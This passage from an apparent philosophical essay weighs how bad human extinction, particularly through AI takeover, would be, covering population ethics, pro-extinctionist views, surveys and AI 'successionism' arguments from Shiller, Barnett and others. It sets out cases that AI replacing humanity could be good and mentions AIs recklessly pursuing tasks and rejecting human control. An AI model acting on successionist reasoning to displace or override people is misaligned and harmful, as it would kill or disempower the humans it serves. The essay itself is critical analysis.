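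Parfit argues against that assumption. What we do now affects who will be born, because it changes which people meet and when they conceive their children. Handfield reckons in *A good exit* that after a hundred years or so, any policy will probably have produced an entirely different set of people than would otherwise have lived. Suppose a government uses up some resource, leaving the people of 2200 poor but with lives still worth living. If the government had saved the resource, other people would have lived instead, and they would have been richer. The wasteful policy seems clearly worse, even though it is worse for no one. In a later article, Parfit (2017) therefore rejects the principle that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one.

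This is a good argument that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. But it doesn't show that a world of happy people is better than an empty one. Someone could prefer that any people who exist be well off, but have no preference about whether people exist at all.

*Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (Da Silva, 2015) builds on a position of McMahan's that tries to close this gap. On this view, being born can be good for a person even though never being born would not have been bad for them. If humanity ends early, the people who are never born are not harmed, but the history of the world contains less good than it could have.

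Da Silva draws the uncomfortable conclusion that if L is just lost welfare, large enough benefits to the present generation could make up for it. With 10^16 lives at stake, each person alive today would have to gain the equivalent of 1.2 million good lives, so this is hardly possible in practice on the total view. It is easier to imagine if *average* welfare matters instead, because one extraordinarily happy generation could then be better than any number of merely happy ones.

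The total view also leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any large population with excellent lives, a larger possible population with lives barely worth living would be better, because its total welfare would be higher. Ten billion lives worth 100 each add up to a trillion, but ten trillion lives worth 0.2 each add up to two trillion. Clifton raises the related problem that a big enough dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, even though only the loss of the utopia seems terrible.

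Parfit couldn't accept the Repugnant Conclusion either. He looked for a theory, which he called Theory X, that would avoid it and several other problems, but admitted that he had failed to find one. The obvious alternatives also have bad results. One is the view that average welfare is what matters. Suppose 100 people have lives worth 50 each. Adding one person whose life is torture, worth −100, lowers the average to 48.5, while adding 100 people with good lives worth 40 lowers it to 45. This view therefore implies that it is better to add the tortured person.

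Another view counts a life as adding value only to the extent that it exceeds some critical level. With a critical level of 20, lives worth 0.2 make the world worse, so the world with ten trillion people is no longer better than the one with ten billion. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) rejects such views, partly because they can imply that adding people who suffer is better than adding people with modestly good lives.

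The choice between the total view and a critical level may not matter much for judging how bad extinction would be. If future lives are worth 60 each, a critical level of 20 reduces L by a third and leaves it enormous. The Repugnant Conclusion is a reason to doubt that more people are always better, but it doesn't follow that losing a very long and happy future would not be bad.

### Thorstad's objection to the arithmetic

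The large-number argument multiplies 10^16 lives by a change in this century's risk. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this assumes humanity will survive the next million centuries if it survives this one. Someone who thinks the present risk is high needs a reason to expect later centuries to be much safer.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. If humanity survives this one, it can expect

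0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

more centuries. With ten billion lives in each, that is 40 billion future lives instead of ten million billion. A precaution that lowers this century's risk by one in a million now saves 40,000 future lives on average, not ten billion. That is still about five times the 8,200 present lives it saves, but a factor of five is very different from a factor of more than a million.

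The more dangerous every century will be, the less there is to gain by getting through this one. People who argue that reducing extinction risk is overwhelmingly important often stress how high the risk is, but this weakens their case if the danger is permanent.

The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. If humanity gets through a perilous period and the risk then falls to one in a million per century, it can expect about a million more centuries, and the original figure is roughly right. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a large and lasting fall. Even cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 1 per cent per century, a huge achievement, would leave only 99 expected centuries, or about a trillion lives.

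The reply may have some force for AI, because the first machines able to overpower people may be a danger that people face only once. But every other cause of extinction, including weapons that nobody has yet invented, would also have to become extremely rare and stay that way.

Thorstad also questions the assumption that the population will stay large. In many countries, people already have too few children to replace themselves. If each generation were a fifth smaller than the one before, all future generations combined would be only four times the size of the present one, even without a catastrophe.

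### If the future is bad

All of these sums treat future lives as good. Mogensen points out that even someone confident that survival is good may need to know *how* good before deciding how much weight to give extinction risk against other priorities. Rozendal (2019), however, argues in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that a future without extinction isn't necessarily more valuable than one with it.

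Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the future contains 100 units more happiness than suffering, and a 30 per cent chance that it contains 100 units more suffering than happiness. Someone who weighs the two equally gets an expected value of 70 − 30 = 40. Someone who gives a net balance of suffering three times the weight gets 70 − 90 = −20, which makes L negative. These two people agree about the possible outcomes and their probabilities but disagree about whether humanity's survival would be good.

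Handfield thinks impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species. Humanity can't last forever, because the stars will burn out, so the alternative to extinction now is extinction later. He thinks that the longer the species exists, the more likely it is to face circumstances in which an earlier end would be better. Later generations could then face a tragic choice between an impartial duty to stop and their own attachments, which give them strong reasons to go on.

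A common reply is that if life became unbearable, later generations could improve it or stop having children, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. This is persuasive for futures in which people have some control over their lives. But people in a permanent dictatorship, or under an AI that kept them alive in misery, might be unable to do either.

### Reasons that don't depend on future happiness

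Someone who rejects the total view can still think that extinction would destroy something besides the lives of the people it kills.

People alive now would bear part of the loss because, as Scheffler argues, so much of what they do relies on others to carry it on. For example, much of the point of researching a disease that nobody will cure for fifty years depends on what later researchers will do. The philosopher James Lenman, whom Handfield cites, compares the dismay of learning that extinction is imminent to that of a couple who had planned on children and find they are infertile.

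Handfield considers this the strongest kind of reason for prolonging the species, but it weakens with distance in time. If people gave up philosophy soon after Handfield's death, that would damage his work much more than Plato's. He argues that these reasons still favour delaying extinction, even though some generation has to be the last and delay seems only to pass the misfortune on to other people. Delay would benefit the people who would otherwise have been last, and those who end up last would not have existed without it.

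Because this harm falls on people who exist, an equivalence theorist could accept much of it. Other arguments go further.

- Johann Frick thinks humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art, a culture or a wonder of nature. The right response to something like that includes wanting it to survive.
- Scheffler adds a reason of this kind to his argument about projects. He thinks we should try to extend the chain of generations, in conditions where people can flourish, whether or not we feel attached to them.
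- Hans Jonas held that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for what they do. Torres quotes him as calling us "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". If we disappeared, so would the moral universe.
- Humanity may have unfinished business, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, which takes many generations.
- Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard appeal to the past. Earlier people made grave sacrifices for later generations and for the long-term future of the species. If we let humanity end, we wrong them, because those sacrifices will not have been worthwhile.

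The last two reasons could stop applying. Once a theory of the universe was finished, nobody would be needed to complete it, so defenders of the unfinished-business argument have to say which projects matter and what would count as finishing them. Similarly, a woman who went hungry in 1944 so that her children could eat got what she wanted if they grew up and had good lives. Kaczmarek and Beard's argument is stronger for people who made sacrifices with humanity's distant future in mind, but there may have been fewer of them.

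These reasons also differ on how bad an AI takeover would be if it left a thousand people alive in a space station. On Jonas's view, a moral universe would still have its foothold if those people were free enough to be responsible for their actions. Frick wants humanity to flourish, not merely survive in a state where it "grimly soldiers on", so he would probably count this outcome as a serious loss. On the total view, nearly all the value would be lost.

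### Does humanity have value of its own?

Fanciullo calls positions like those of Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard *additional value views*, because they value something in addition to the welfare of future people. He finds them attractive at first sight but argues that they face problems when humanity's own value conflicts with people's welfare.

Supporters of these views accept that it would be better for humanity to die out peacefully if every future person were certain to be miserable. The additional value must therefore be limited, and Fanciullo asks how large it could be.

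His argument is easiest to follow with a future of only 1,000 people. If all of them have lives barely worth living, at +1 each, this future is better than extinction. If all of them have lives just bad enough not to be worth living, at −1 each, he expects supporters of additional value to agree that extinction is better. If the good lives become bad ones, one at a time, survival stops being better than extinction at some point. Total welfare is 0 with 500 of each, and −2 with 499 good lives and 501 bad ones.

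If this happens as soon as the total goes below zero, humanity's own value hardly matters, because it can't outweigh even 2 units of bad. If it happens later, say with 650 bad lives and a total of −300, humanity's own value is substantial, but there seems to be no reason to choose 650 rather than 640 or 700.

A supporter could say that in some middle range neither outcome is better and the two aren't exactly equal, much as neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius. Fanciullo replies that this range must also end somewhere, and that any particular end point would again be arbitrary. He thinks this difficulty is a reason to prefer the simpler view that only welfare counts, though he doesn't claim to have refuted additional value views.

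It is a fairly weak reason. Anyone who cares about two things has to trade them off without a formula. People who value both honesty and kindness can't say exactly how much pain a lie must prevent before it is justified, but few conclude that honesty is worthless. Someone who cares only about welfare also has to decide, for example, how many mild headaches are as bad as a year of agony.

Fanciullo has since narrowed the objection. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025; in print January 2026) separates outright value views from conditional ones. On a conditional view, humanity has value of its own only if some condition holds, such as people's lives being good enough. Similarly, winning a race is an achievement only if the runner didn't cheat, and cheating cancels the achievement rather than outweighing it.

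In the example with 1,000 people, humanity's own value could be 300 when total welfare is 0, and 0 when total welfare is −2. The condition would cause this sudden drop, so the drop wouldn't show that the value was tiny. Fanciullo now thinks that many conditional views avoid the earlier objections entirely, though they still face a challenge. One obvious worry is why such a great value should vanish when a single life gets slightly worse.

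Clifton examines another alternative to utilitarianism, that extinction is bad because it would end rational activity. He rejects it with regret, because the objections to the utilitarian view apply to it even more strongly. We have reason to help existing people become rational, but apparently not to create new people who would be rational.

Clifton's objection works best against someone who wants as much rational activity as possible. Jonas can avoid part of it because he wants there to always be *some* beings who can act responsibly, and a few may be enough. But he still has to explain why going from a few to none is so terrible if creating more of them has no value.

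### What people say when asked

Schubert and colleagues asked members of the public about Parfit's comparison. They replaced peace and nuclear war with "no catastrophe" and "a catastrophe", and lowered the lesser catastrophe's death toll from 99 to 80 per cent of people to make recovery more plausible. In all, about 2,500 members of the British and American public and Oxford students took part.

Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80 per cent of people dying, or from 80 per cent to everyone. Schubert and colleagues describe people who chose the second step as finding extinction uniquely bad.

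Some participants saw other versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In a third, participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, they were told that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

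| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. In the basic version, more than three quarters of the British participants who answered the second question thought the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent of people dying was worse than the step from there to extinction. The team's own replications with American and student samples gave much the same pattern, except that the effect of sterilisation in the American sample was small enough to be due to chance.

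Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and overlook the long-term consequences. The results for zebras and sterilisation fit this, since both versions make the immediate harm to people less prominent. The result for the version promising a happy future is harder to interpret, because participants also read that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture forever, which the basic version left out. Some of those persuaded may have cared more about knowledge and culture than about future happiness.

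The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, which was 17 per cent of participants in the basic British version and about a third of the Oxford students. Some of them may have thought extinction was better than a catastrophe with survivors, or even better than no catastrophe.

A summary on the Future of Life Institute website concludes that people's views on extinction may be relatively unstable. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so more thought might move the public towards Parfit's view. But this was a correlation, and people who do well on such tests can still be wrong about ethics.

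In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese people whether extinction within the next century would be good or bad, though they did not repeat Parfit's comparison. Between 66 and 70 per cent of each sample said it would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said good, and the rest said neither. When Schubert and colleagues gave an earlier American sample only two options, 78 per cent chose bad.

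Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of possible reasons why human extinction would be bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. The first two concern more than the deaths themselves. On average, people considered extinction bad even if it involved no suffering.

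So if "bad by human standards" means bad by the values most people hold, a clear majority in these samples supports premise 5. There is also some support for the claim that extinction would be *very* bad, since Americans rated it 5.6 on average on a scale where 7 meant extremely bad. But whether most people agree with Parfit that extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe with survivors depends on what they have just read.

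People also give preventing extinction less priority than the large-number argument would suggest. Americans ranked preventing it sixth out of eight social issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another sample, the median American thought the chance of extinction this century would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing it became society's top priority.

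People who work to prevent extinction mostly think differently. Schubert and colleagues also gave the basic comparison to a small group recruited through effective altruism and existential risk networks, all of whom considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Extinction seemed uniquely bad to 24 of the 28 who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. They may be right, but most of the public doesn't think, without prompting, that extinction is far worse than any other disaster.

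## Whether human standards are the ones to judge by

According to premise 5, the death of every human would be very bad *by human standards*. This qualification makes the premise easier to defend. A forest fire that destroys a village is very bad by the villagers' standards, even though it benefits some beetles that breed in burnt wood. Likewise, premise 5 would still be true if an AI that wanted the Earth for something else ranked human extinction as a success.

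How much we concede by adding the qualifier depends on what "human standards" means. If it means human interests, only what happens to people counts, and it makes no difference whether happy machines live on Earth afterwards. If it means the values most people hold, the best evidence is the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, in which fewer than one in ten respondents called extinction good. If it means the moral theories that humans defend, the qualifier doesn't exclude the theories of people who would welcome extinction, because those theories are human too.

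A critic could also accept premise 5 and deny that it matters. The abolition of slavery was very bad by the standards of slave owners, but that was no reason to keep it. Perhaps human standards are similarly biased in favour of humanity, even if it does great harm or something better could replace it.

### The case for a world without people

Benatar begins his argument by comparing a person existing with the same person never existing. If the person exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If they never exist, Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even though nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it.

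| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| **Pleasure** | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm because existence includes something bad and non-existence doesn't. Torres explains that the same reasoning applies to the whole species. Humanity's survival would bring both good and bad, while its end would bring only what is good or not bad, so the absence of humanity would be positively good.

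The asymmetry fits the common view that we should avoid creating a miserable child but have no duty to create a happy one. But it also implies that even someone who would have eighty happy years and one stubbed toe would have been better off never existing, which is much harder to accept. Never existing avoids the stubbed toe, and according to Benatar the absence of the happy years is not bad. The weak point is the bottom right cell, because something can be "not bad" and still be worse than the alternative. An evening at home is not bad, but it may be worse than a wonderful party.

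Others think the world should be empty because life contains too much suffering. The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer saw life as a cycle of need and boredom, and thought it would have been better if Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. Eduard von Hartmann wanted civilisation to keep developing science until it found a way to end all life in the universe. A more modest version relies on statistics, such as the estimates Torres cites that 735 million people are malnourished, 280 million have depression and 50 million live in modern slavery. These figures show enormous suffering, but judging whether human life is bad overall requires counting the good as well. A reviewer of Torres's paper made the similar point that the number of well-off people is also growing. Torres replies that suffering counts for more than happiness.

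Knutsson (2022) discusses the view that human extinction would be "less bad" than continued existence, for reasons that include the horrors some people suffer. Someone who holds this view might give priority to preventing extreme suffering and think that no number of pleasant afternoons can make up for one person being tortured. It doesn't follow that extinction would be good, and Knutsson would not call an empty world good either. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* adds s-risks, scenarios with suffering on an astronomical scale, perhaps because future people create vast numbers of digital minds and treat them badly.

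The same list includes the idea that humanity deserves to die out as punishment for slavery, the Holocaust and the World Wars. This is the weakest argument on the list, because extinction would punish survivors of atrocities and newborn babies.

Environmentalists have a different reason, which is the damage that people do to other species. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children, under the motto "May we live long and die out". The numbers on the other side can be overwhelming if animals' experiences count. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* considers the view that moral concern should be proportional to a creature's capacity for pain and pleasure. There are about 10^19 insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity, together they count for as much as

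10^19 × 10^−6 = 10^13

humans, or about 1,200 times the number of people alive.

This wouldn't show that humans should die out, because we don't know whether people are good or bad for insects overall. If a typical insect's life contains more suffering than pleasure, replacing a meadow with a car park may prevent a lot of suffering. The arguments for extinction can therefore conflict, as a commenter on the list points out. Someone who wants to protect nature wants more wild animals, but Benatar's reasoning, applied to animals, implies that there should be fewer.

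### Why most of its defenders would condemn an AI attack

Most pro-extinctionists, including Benatar, object to killing people. The asymmetry concerns whether to start lives, and people who already exist have something to lose. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement rejects any method that causes suffering or shortens lives. Knutsson sets killing everyone aside and defends much milder acts, such as arguing that governments should spend less on colonising space and more on preventing violence. Torres found few exceptions. One is the Gaia Liberation Front, which calls humanity a "cancer" on the biosphere and has urged radicals to exterminate it.

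It is less clear that everyone who rejects killing can do so consistently. On a pro-extinctionist view, the badness of an attack is the harm of the deaths minus the good of there being no more humans. Suppose that preventing a future human life does a tenth as much good as a death does harm. If ten billion people would be born each century, preventing 820 years of births would do enough good to offset the deaths of all 8.2 billion people now alive. Someone who simply adds up the good and the bad would then have to prefer killing everyone to letting humanity last longer than that.

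Most pro-extinctionists can avoid this by holding that people have rights and that gains elsewhere don't override them. They can then call the attack monstrously wrong and still prefer the empty world that follows. But premise 5 is about how bad the outcome is, and rights determine only whether the act is wrong. A pro-extinctionist who thinks G is bigger than N could therefore condemn the attack without accepting premise 5.

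An AI attack also probably wouldn't produce the world pro-extinctionists want, which gives them a practical reason to oppose it. Knutsson is explicitly concerned with extinction in which nothing replaces humans, but after a takeover an AI would remain. It might create minds that suffer, and if AI industry boiled the oceans, as Greenblatt describes, that would be a disaster for every other species. Another commenter on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* notes that conflict and careless AI development raise the risk of vast suffering as well as extinction. One committed antinatalist in the same discussion asks who would take care of all the suffering animals if humans were gone.

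### The people who want AI to take over

Some people look forward to human extinction because they admire intelligence and progress and think machines will take both further. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, as writing that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that although AIs might "displace us from existence", we should not resist. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over.

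A Vox reporter attended a symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness and asked whether an AI might carry it further. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. One researcher from a major AI company said he was fine with humans not surviving, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Attending didn't imply agreement, since the former congressman Brad Carson went to argue that AI should remain a tool.

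Musk has since sounded closer to Page. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes a post from October 2026 in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then does nothing more. Many readers took the post to mean that AI should replace people, but Musk didn't say in it what should happen to them.

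*“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes people who want independent AIs to replace humanity from those who want humans to turn themselves into something else, for instance by uploading their minds. The investor Peter Thiel seems closer to the second group. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interview in which Thiel hesitated for a long time before agreeing that the human race should survive, then said he wanted people to be able to change their whole bodies and minds. Torres also distinguishes people who expect ordinary humans to live alongside their successors from people who want ordinary humans gone, but doubts that coexistence would last.

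Others expect AI to rule and only hope it will be kind. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a big AI lab who saw no alternative to permanent disempowerment under a benevolent AI. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Some leaders reject replacement outright, at least in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in May 2026 that the company wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*).

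*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that these ideas spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and it is a relief to believe that being replaced would be heroic or inevitable. This may well be true of some people, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Their opponents have a motive too, since they don't want to be replaced.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The most careful defence of replacement is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant features they like, including consciousness, love and artistic insight, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and insatiable desires.

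Shiller's argument starts from a principle many people accept, that it is wrong to make ourselves slightly better off if this makes future generations much worse off, even if our choice also changes who will be born. He thinks anyone who accepts this should also accept the reverse, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, that we should make future generations much better off if we can do so by giving up comparatively little. It is hard to accept only one of these principles, because when our choices determine who exists, we can't make any particular future person worse off. We can only choose between a future with better lives and one with worse lives.

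Shiller then applies the principle to AI. Suppose the land, energy and materials that support human lives could support much better artificial lives. The next generation would then be better off if it were artificial, so Shiller concludes that we should arrange for our own extinction and leave the planet to our creations.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfections give human life its depth. He replies that we could design artificial beings with exactly the imperfections that are good for them, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us the ideal level of imperfections such as cancer. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks it would probably be easier to start from scratch, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be far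 more varied, and that we could keep a small number of humans if the species mattered for its own sake.

That last concession considerably weakens the case for extinction. If keeping a few small communities would take almost no resources, there is little reason to get rid of them. And if the AIs could spread into space, Greenblatt's estimates suggest that they could spare everyone using less than a billionth of their resources. Shiller's argument would then still favour creating happy AIs, but humans wouldn't have to disappear to make room for them.

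Shiller's argument also doesn't support an AI attack. He says it doesn't justify imposing extinction on people who don't want it, and he imagines each generation of humans being smaller than the last and living alongside artificial descendants. The Future Beneficence Principle applies only when existing people would lose comparatively little, so it would hardly apply if everyone on Earth were killed.

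A simpler utilitarian argument doesn't have this limit. Suppose one human life is worth 100 units, and the same resources could support 1,000 digital minds whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each. Replacing the human raises the total from 100 to 1,000. *Eigenism* (2026) calls this the temptation of replacement and treats it as a version of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Its answer uses the Shapley value, a game theory method that divides credit among the members of a group according to what each one adds. If a task needs one AI and there are 1,000 identical copies, each copy gets a thousandth of the credit, so adding more copies creates no extra value. This blocks the replacement, but it also ties a person's value to what they contribute. Someone with no friends and no job may contribute very little to any group, and killing them would still be terrible.

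### Barnett's argument from impartiality

Barnett thinks it is arbitrary, from an impartial standpoint, to prefer human values to AI values. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he points out that a utilitarian who cares about satisfying preferences has no reason to mind whose they are. An AI that wants to catalogue prime numbers and a person who wants to grow roses both count. He thinks AIs will probably satisfy their preferences whether or not those match ours, so he concludes that work on aligning AI with human values is not clearly beneficial on utilitarian grounds, though it may not be harmful either.

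If Barnett is right about impartiality, a utilitarian can't assume that the universe would lose most of its value if AIs took it over. He is not defending killing people, and he expects most misaligned AIs to trade with humans and obey the law.

A critic in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* accepts the utilitarian framework but still disagrees. The critic expects nearly all future value to come from people or AIs deliberately trying to create it, and very little to arise as a by-product of economic activity. Suppose minds designed for happiness get 1,000 times as much happiness from a unit of energy as AIs running factories. A civilisation that spends 1 per cent of its energy on such minds then gets about ten times as much happiness from them as from everything else. If the critic is right, it matters a great deal whether whoever controls the future cares about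 creating good lives.

### What the successors would have to be like

AI successors could make up for some of the loss only if their own lives were good, which on most views requires consciousness, or if their values led them to create or protect something good. Either could be true without the other, since a cruel AI might enjoy its life enormously and an AI with no experiences might fill the galaxy with happy animals.

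Nobody knows whether AIs can be conscious. Shiller thinks that if artificial parts can do everything neurons do, there would be strong pressure to believe that the resulting minds have experiences too, but he assumes this without defending it. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) takes the opposite view, that an AI without a metabolism would be a "philosophical zombie", which behaves like a conscious being but has no inner life. If so, a galaxy full of intelligent machines would contain nothing of value to anyone who values only experience. Barnett accepts that his argument is much weaker if unaligned AIs are less likely to be conscious than aligned ones.

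If AIs can have minds like ours, it would be hard to justify ignoring their interests. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that an AI with no morally relevant difference from a human would deserve similar moral consideration. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss digital minds whose claims to resources could be stronger than any human's, partly because people could mass-produce them and their combined benefits would be vast.

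The large numbers can make an AI future seem very good or very bad. Suppose AI successors would have 100 times as many lives as humanity's own future, each as good or as bad as a human life is good. There is a 50 per cent chance that they are conscious. If they are, there is a 60 per cent chance that their lives are good and a 40 per cent chance that they are bad. Counting the human future as 1, the expected value of the AI future is

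100 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 10

or ten times the human future. If the chance of good lives falls from 60 to 45 per cent, the answer is −5. A small change in a guess about the happiness of beings that don't exist yet is enough to turn the takeover from a huge gain into a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to rely on the calculation in either direction.

### Why killing everyone would be a bad start

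An AI that kills everyone gives us evidence about its values. Suppose we think at first that a powerful AI is equally likely to have good values or bad ones. An AI with good values would have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and an AI with bad values a 25 per cent chance. If it does kill everyone, the probability that its values were good falls to

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 4 per cent

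This is much weaker evidence about whether the AI is conscious or enjoys its existence, since many cruel people have enjoyed their lives. It also relies on an ordinary idea of good values. A strict total utilitarian AI might kill 8.2 billion people to reach a few more galaxies and fill them with happy minds. That could be the right thing to do under total utilitarianism, which many people would see as a reason to doubt the theory.

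Humans may also be entitled to favor themselves somewhat. Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, argues that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point and that value is always value *to* someone: "And we're valuable to us." This would undercut the successionists' appeal to the universe, but it is a stronger claim than that requires, and it would make the slave owners' standards as good as anyone's.

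Shiller thinks that attachment to our species resembles biases in favour of our own race or sex. The comparison is a good objection to someone who would torture a conscious AI because it isn't human, but a weak one to someone who merely refuses to die. A woman who won't give up her house to a family that would enjoy it more isn't prejudiced against the family. The possible AIs have an even weaker claim than that family, because AIs that are never created aren't deprived of anything.

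Later lives also can't compensate the people who died. If a man murders a couple, moves into their home and raises five happy children there, the children have done nothing wrong, but their happiness gives nothing back to the couple, who have lost everything. Someone who holds the total view might say that the world contains more good than before. On that view, the successors' lives could likewise outweigh the deaths in an AI attack, but they wouldn't make those deaths any less bad for the victims.

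Some forms of succession don't involve killing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. In the comments on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, one reader agrees that many versions of succession are bad and that irreversible changes need great care, but thinks it is too early to rule out every version. This position is sensible, and it counts against an attack, which couldn't be undone. If people survive, they can still decide to create successors in a hundred years, when they may know whether AIs are conscious.

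### How much human values differ

The phrase "human standards" implies that humans share a set of values that AIs might lack. Carlsmith questions this in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He begins with Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be almost worthless. For example, a mind that never got bored might spend eternity repeating its single best experience. But some of Carlsmith's friends think such a future would be fine. If Yudkowsky is right about fragility, these friends are "paperclippers" relative to him, as dangerous as an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips.

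The argument is that two sets of values can agree about every ordinary choice but favor very different outcomes when someone with enormous power pursues the best one possible. Carlsmith uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity and disapprove of robbing the poor. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism might lead to a universe full of rats on heroin, and a religious morality to everyone singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Similarly, classical utilitarians and people who care only about reducing suffering agree on a lot, but with unlimited power the utilitarians would aim for endless bliss and the others for nothingness.

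Carlsmith argues that hardly anyone could meet the standard that people often set for AI, which is to be safe with absolute power. People with different values manage to live together partly because none of them has that much power. He doesn't conclude that people are as dangerous to one another as a hostile AI would be, and he thinks a great many humans would make a much better future than one full of paperclips. He adds that a balance of power among AIs wouldn't protect humans if all the AIs were indifferent to them.

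One reader of the essay objects that if adding powerful beings with different values were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too. The reader doubts that anyone would be better off, even in purely selfish terms, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This is a good reason not to fear AIs merely because they are different, but, as the reader accepts, it is less reassuring about AIs that form a coalition against humans.

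These disagreements affect premise 5 less than one might expect, because people disagree most about distant and unfamiliar outcomes, such as a galaxy of digital minds, and much less about whether it is bad to kill someone who wants to live. By human standards, the badness of the deaths (N) is therefore fairly clear, while the value of the lost future (L) is much less clear.

### Would a human takeover be worse?

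A human dictator might use AI to take over the world, and some people think this would be worse than an AI taking over. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AIs for being honest and helpful. Humans can also be vengeful or sadistic, and someone willing to conquer the world is probably more so than average, while an AI with strange goals may have no interest in making anyone suffer.

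But an AI that had seized power wouldn't be average either. Its developers would have failed to make it accept human control, and they may well have failed to give it good values too. Developers also train AIs to complete tasks, and the break-ins of 2026 show how recklessly an AI can pursue one. We know roughly what human tyrants want, and most of them like friendship, food and music. An AI's goals could include nothing that any human would value. The comparison is therefore uncertain and depends partly on whether a wasted future is worse than a cruel one.

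A human takeover would leave at least one person alive, so it wouldn't be extinction. If it were worse than extinction, that would be a strong reason not to protect humanity from AI by giving one person control of the AI, but it wouldn't make extinction any less bad.

### How the views compare

The table applies each view to three outcomes, each compared with humanity continuing to exist. "Mixed" means that, on that view, the outcome has something very bad about it and something good. Some cells extend a view to a case its defenders may not have discussed.

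| View | Violent extinction, nothing of value afterwards | Violent extinction, valuable AI successors | Peaceful, voluntary dying out, no successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | **Very bad:** billions die early and against their will | **Very bad:** the successors' lives don't reduce the harm to the victims | **Neutral:** nobody is harmed, if the last generation lives comfortably |
| Total view, counting AI lives | **Very bad:** the deaths, plus all future happiness | **Mixed:** the successors' happiness could outweigh the deaths | **Very bad:** all future happiness is lost |
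| Humanity has value of its own | **Very bad:** the deaths, plus the loss of humanity | **Very bad:** successors don't bring humanity back | **Very bad:** humanity is lost even though nobody is killed |
| Benatar's asymmetry | **Mixed:** the killing is terrible, but no more people are born | **Very bad:** the killing, plus new beings who can suffer | **Good:** no more people are born, and nobody is killed |
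| Priority for extreme suffering | **Mixed:** a terrible end, but no human suffering afterwards | **Mixed:** the same, if none of the successors suffer badly | **Good:** less suffering than if humanity continued |
| Priority for nature | **Mixed:** most defenders condemn the killing, but other species may recover | **Mixed:** the same, if the successors leave room for other species | **Good:** nature recovers and nobody is killed |
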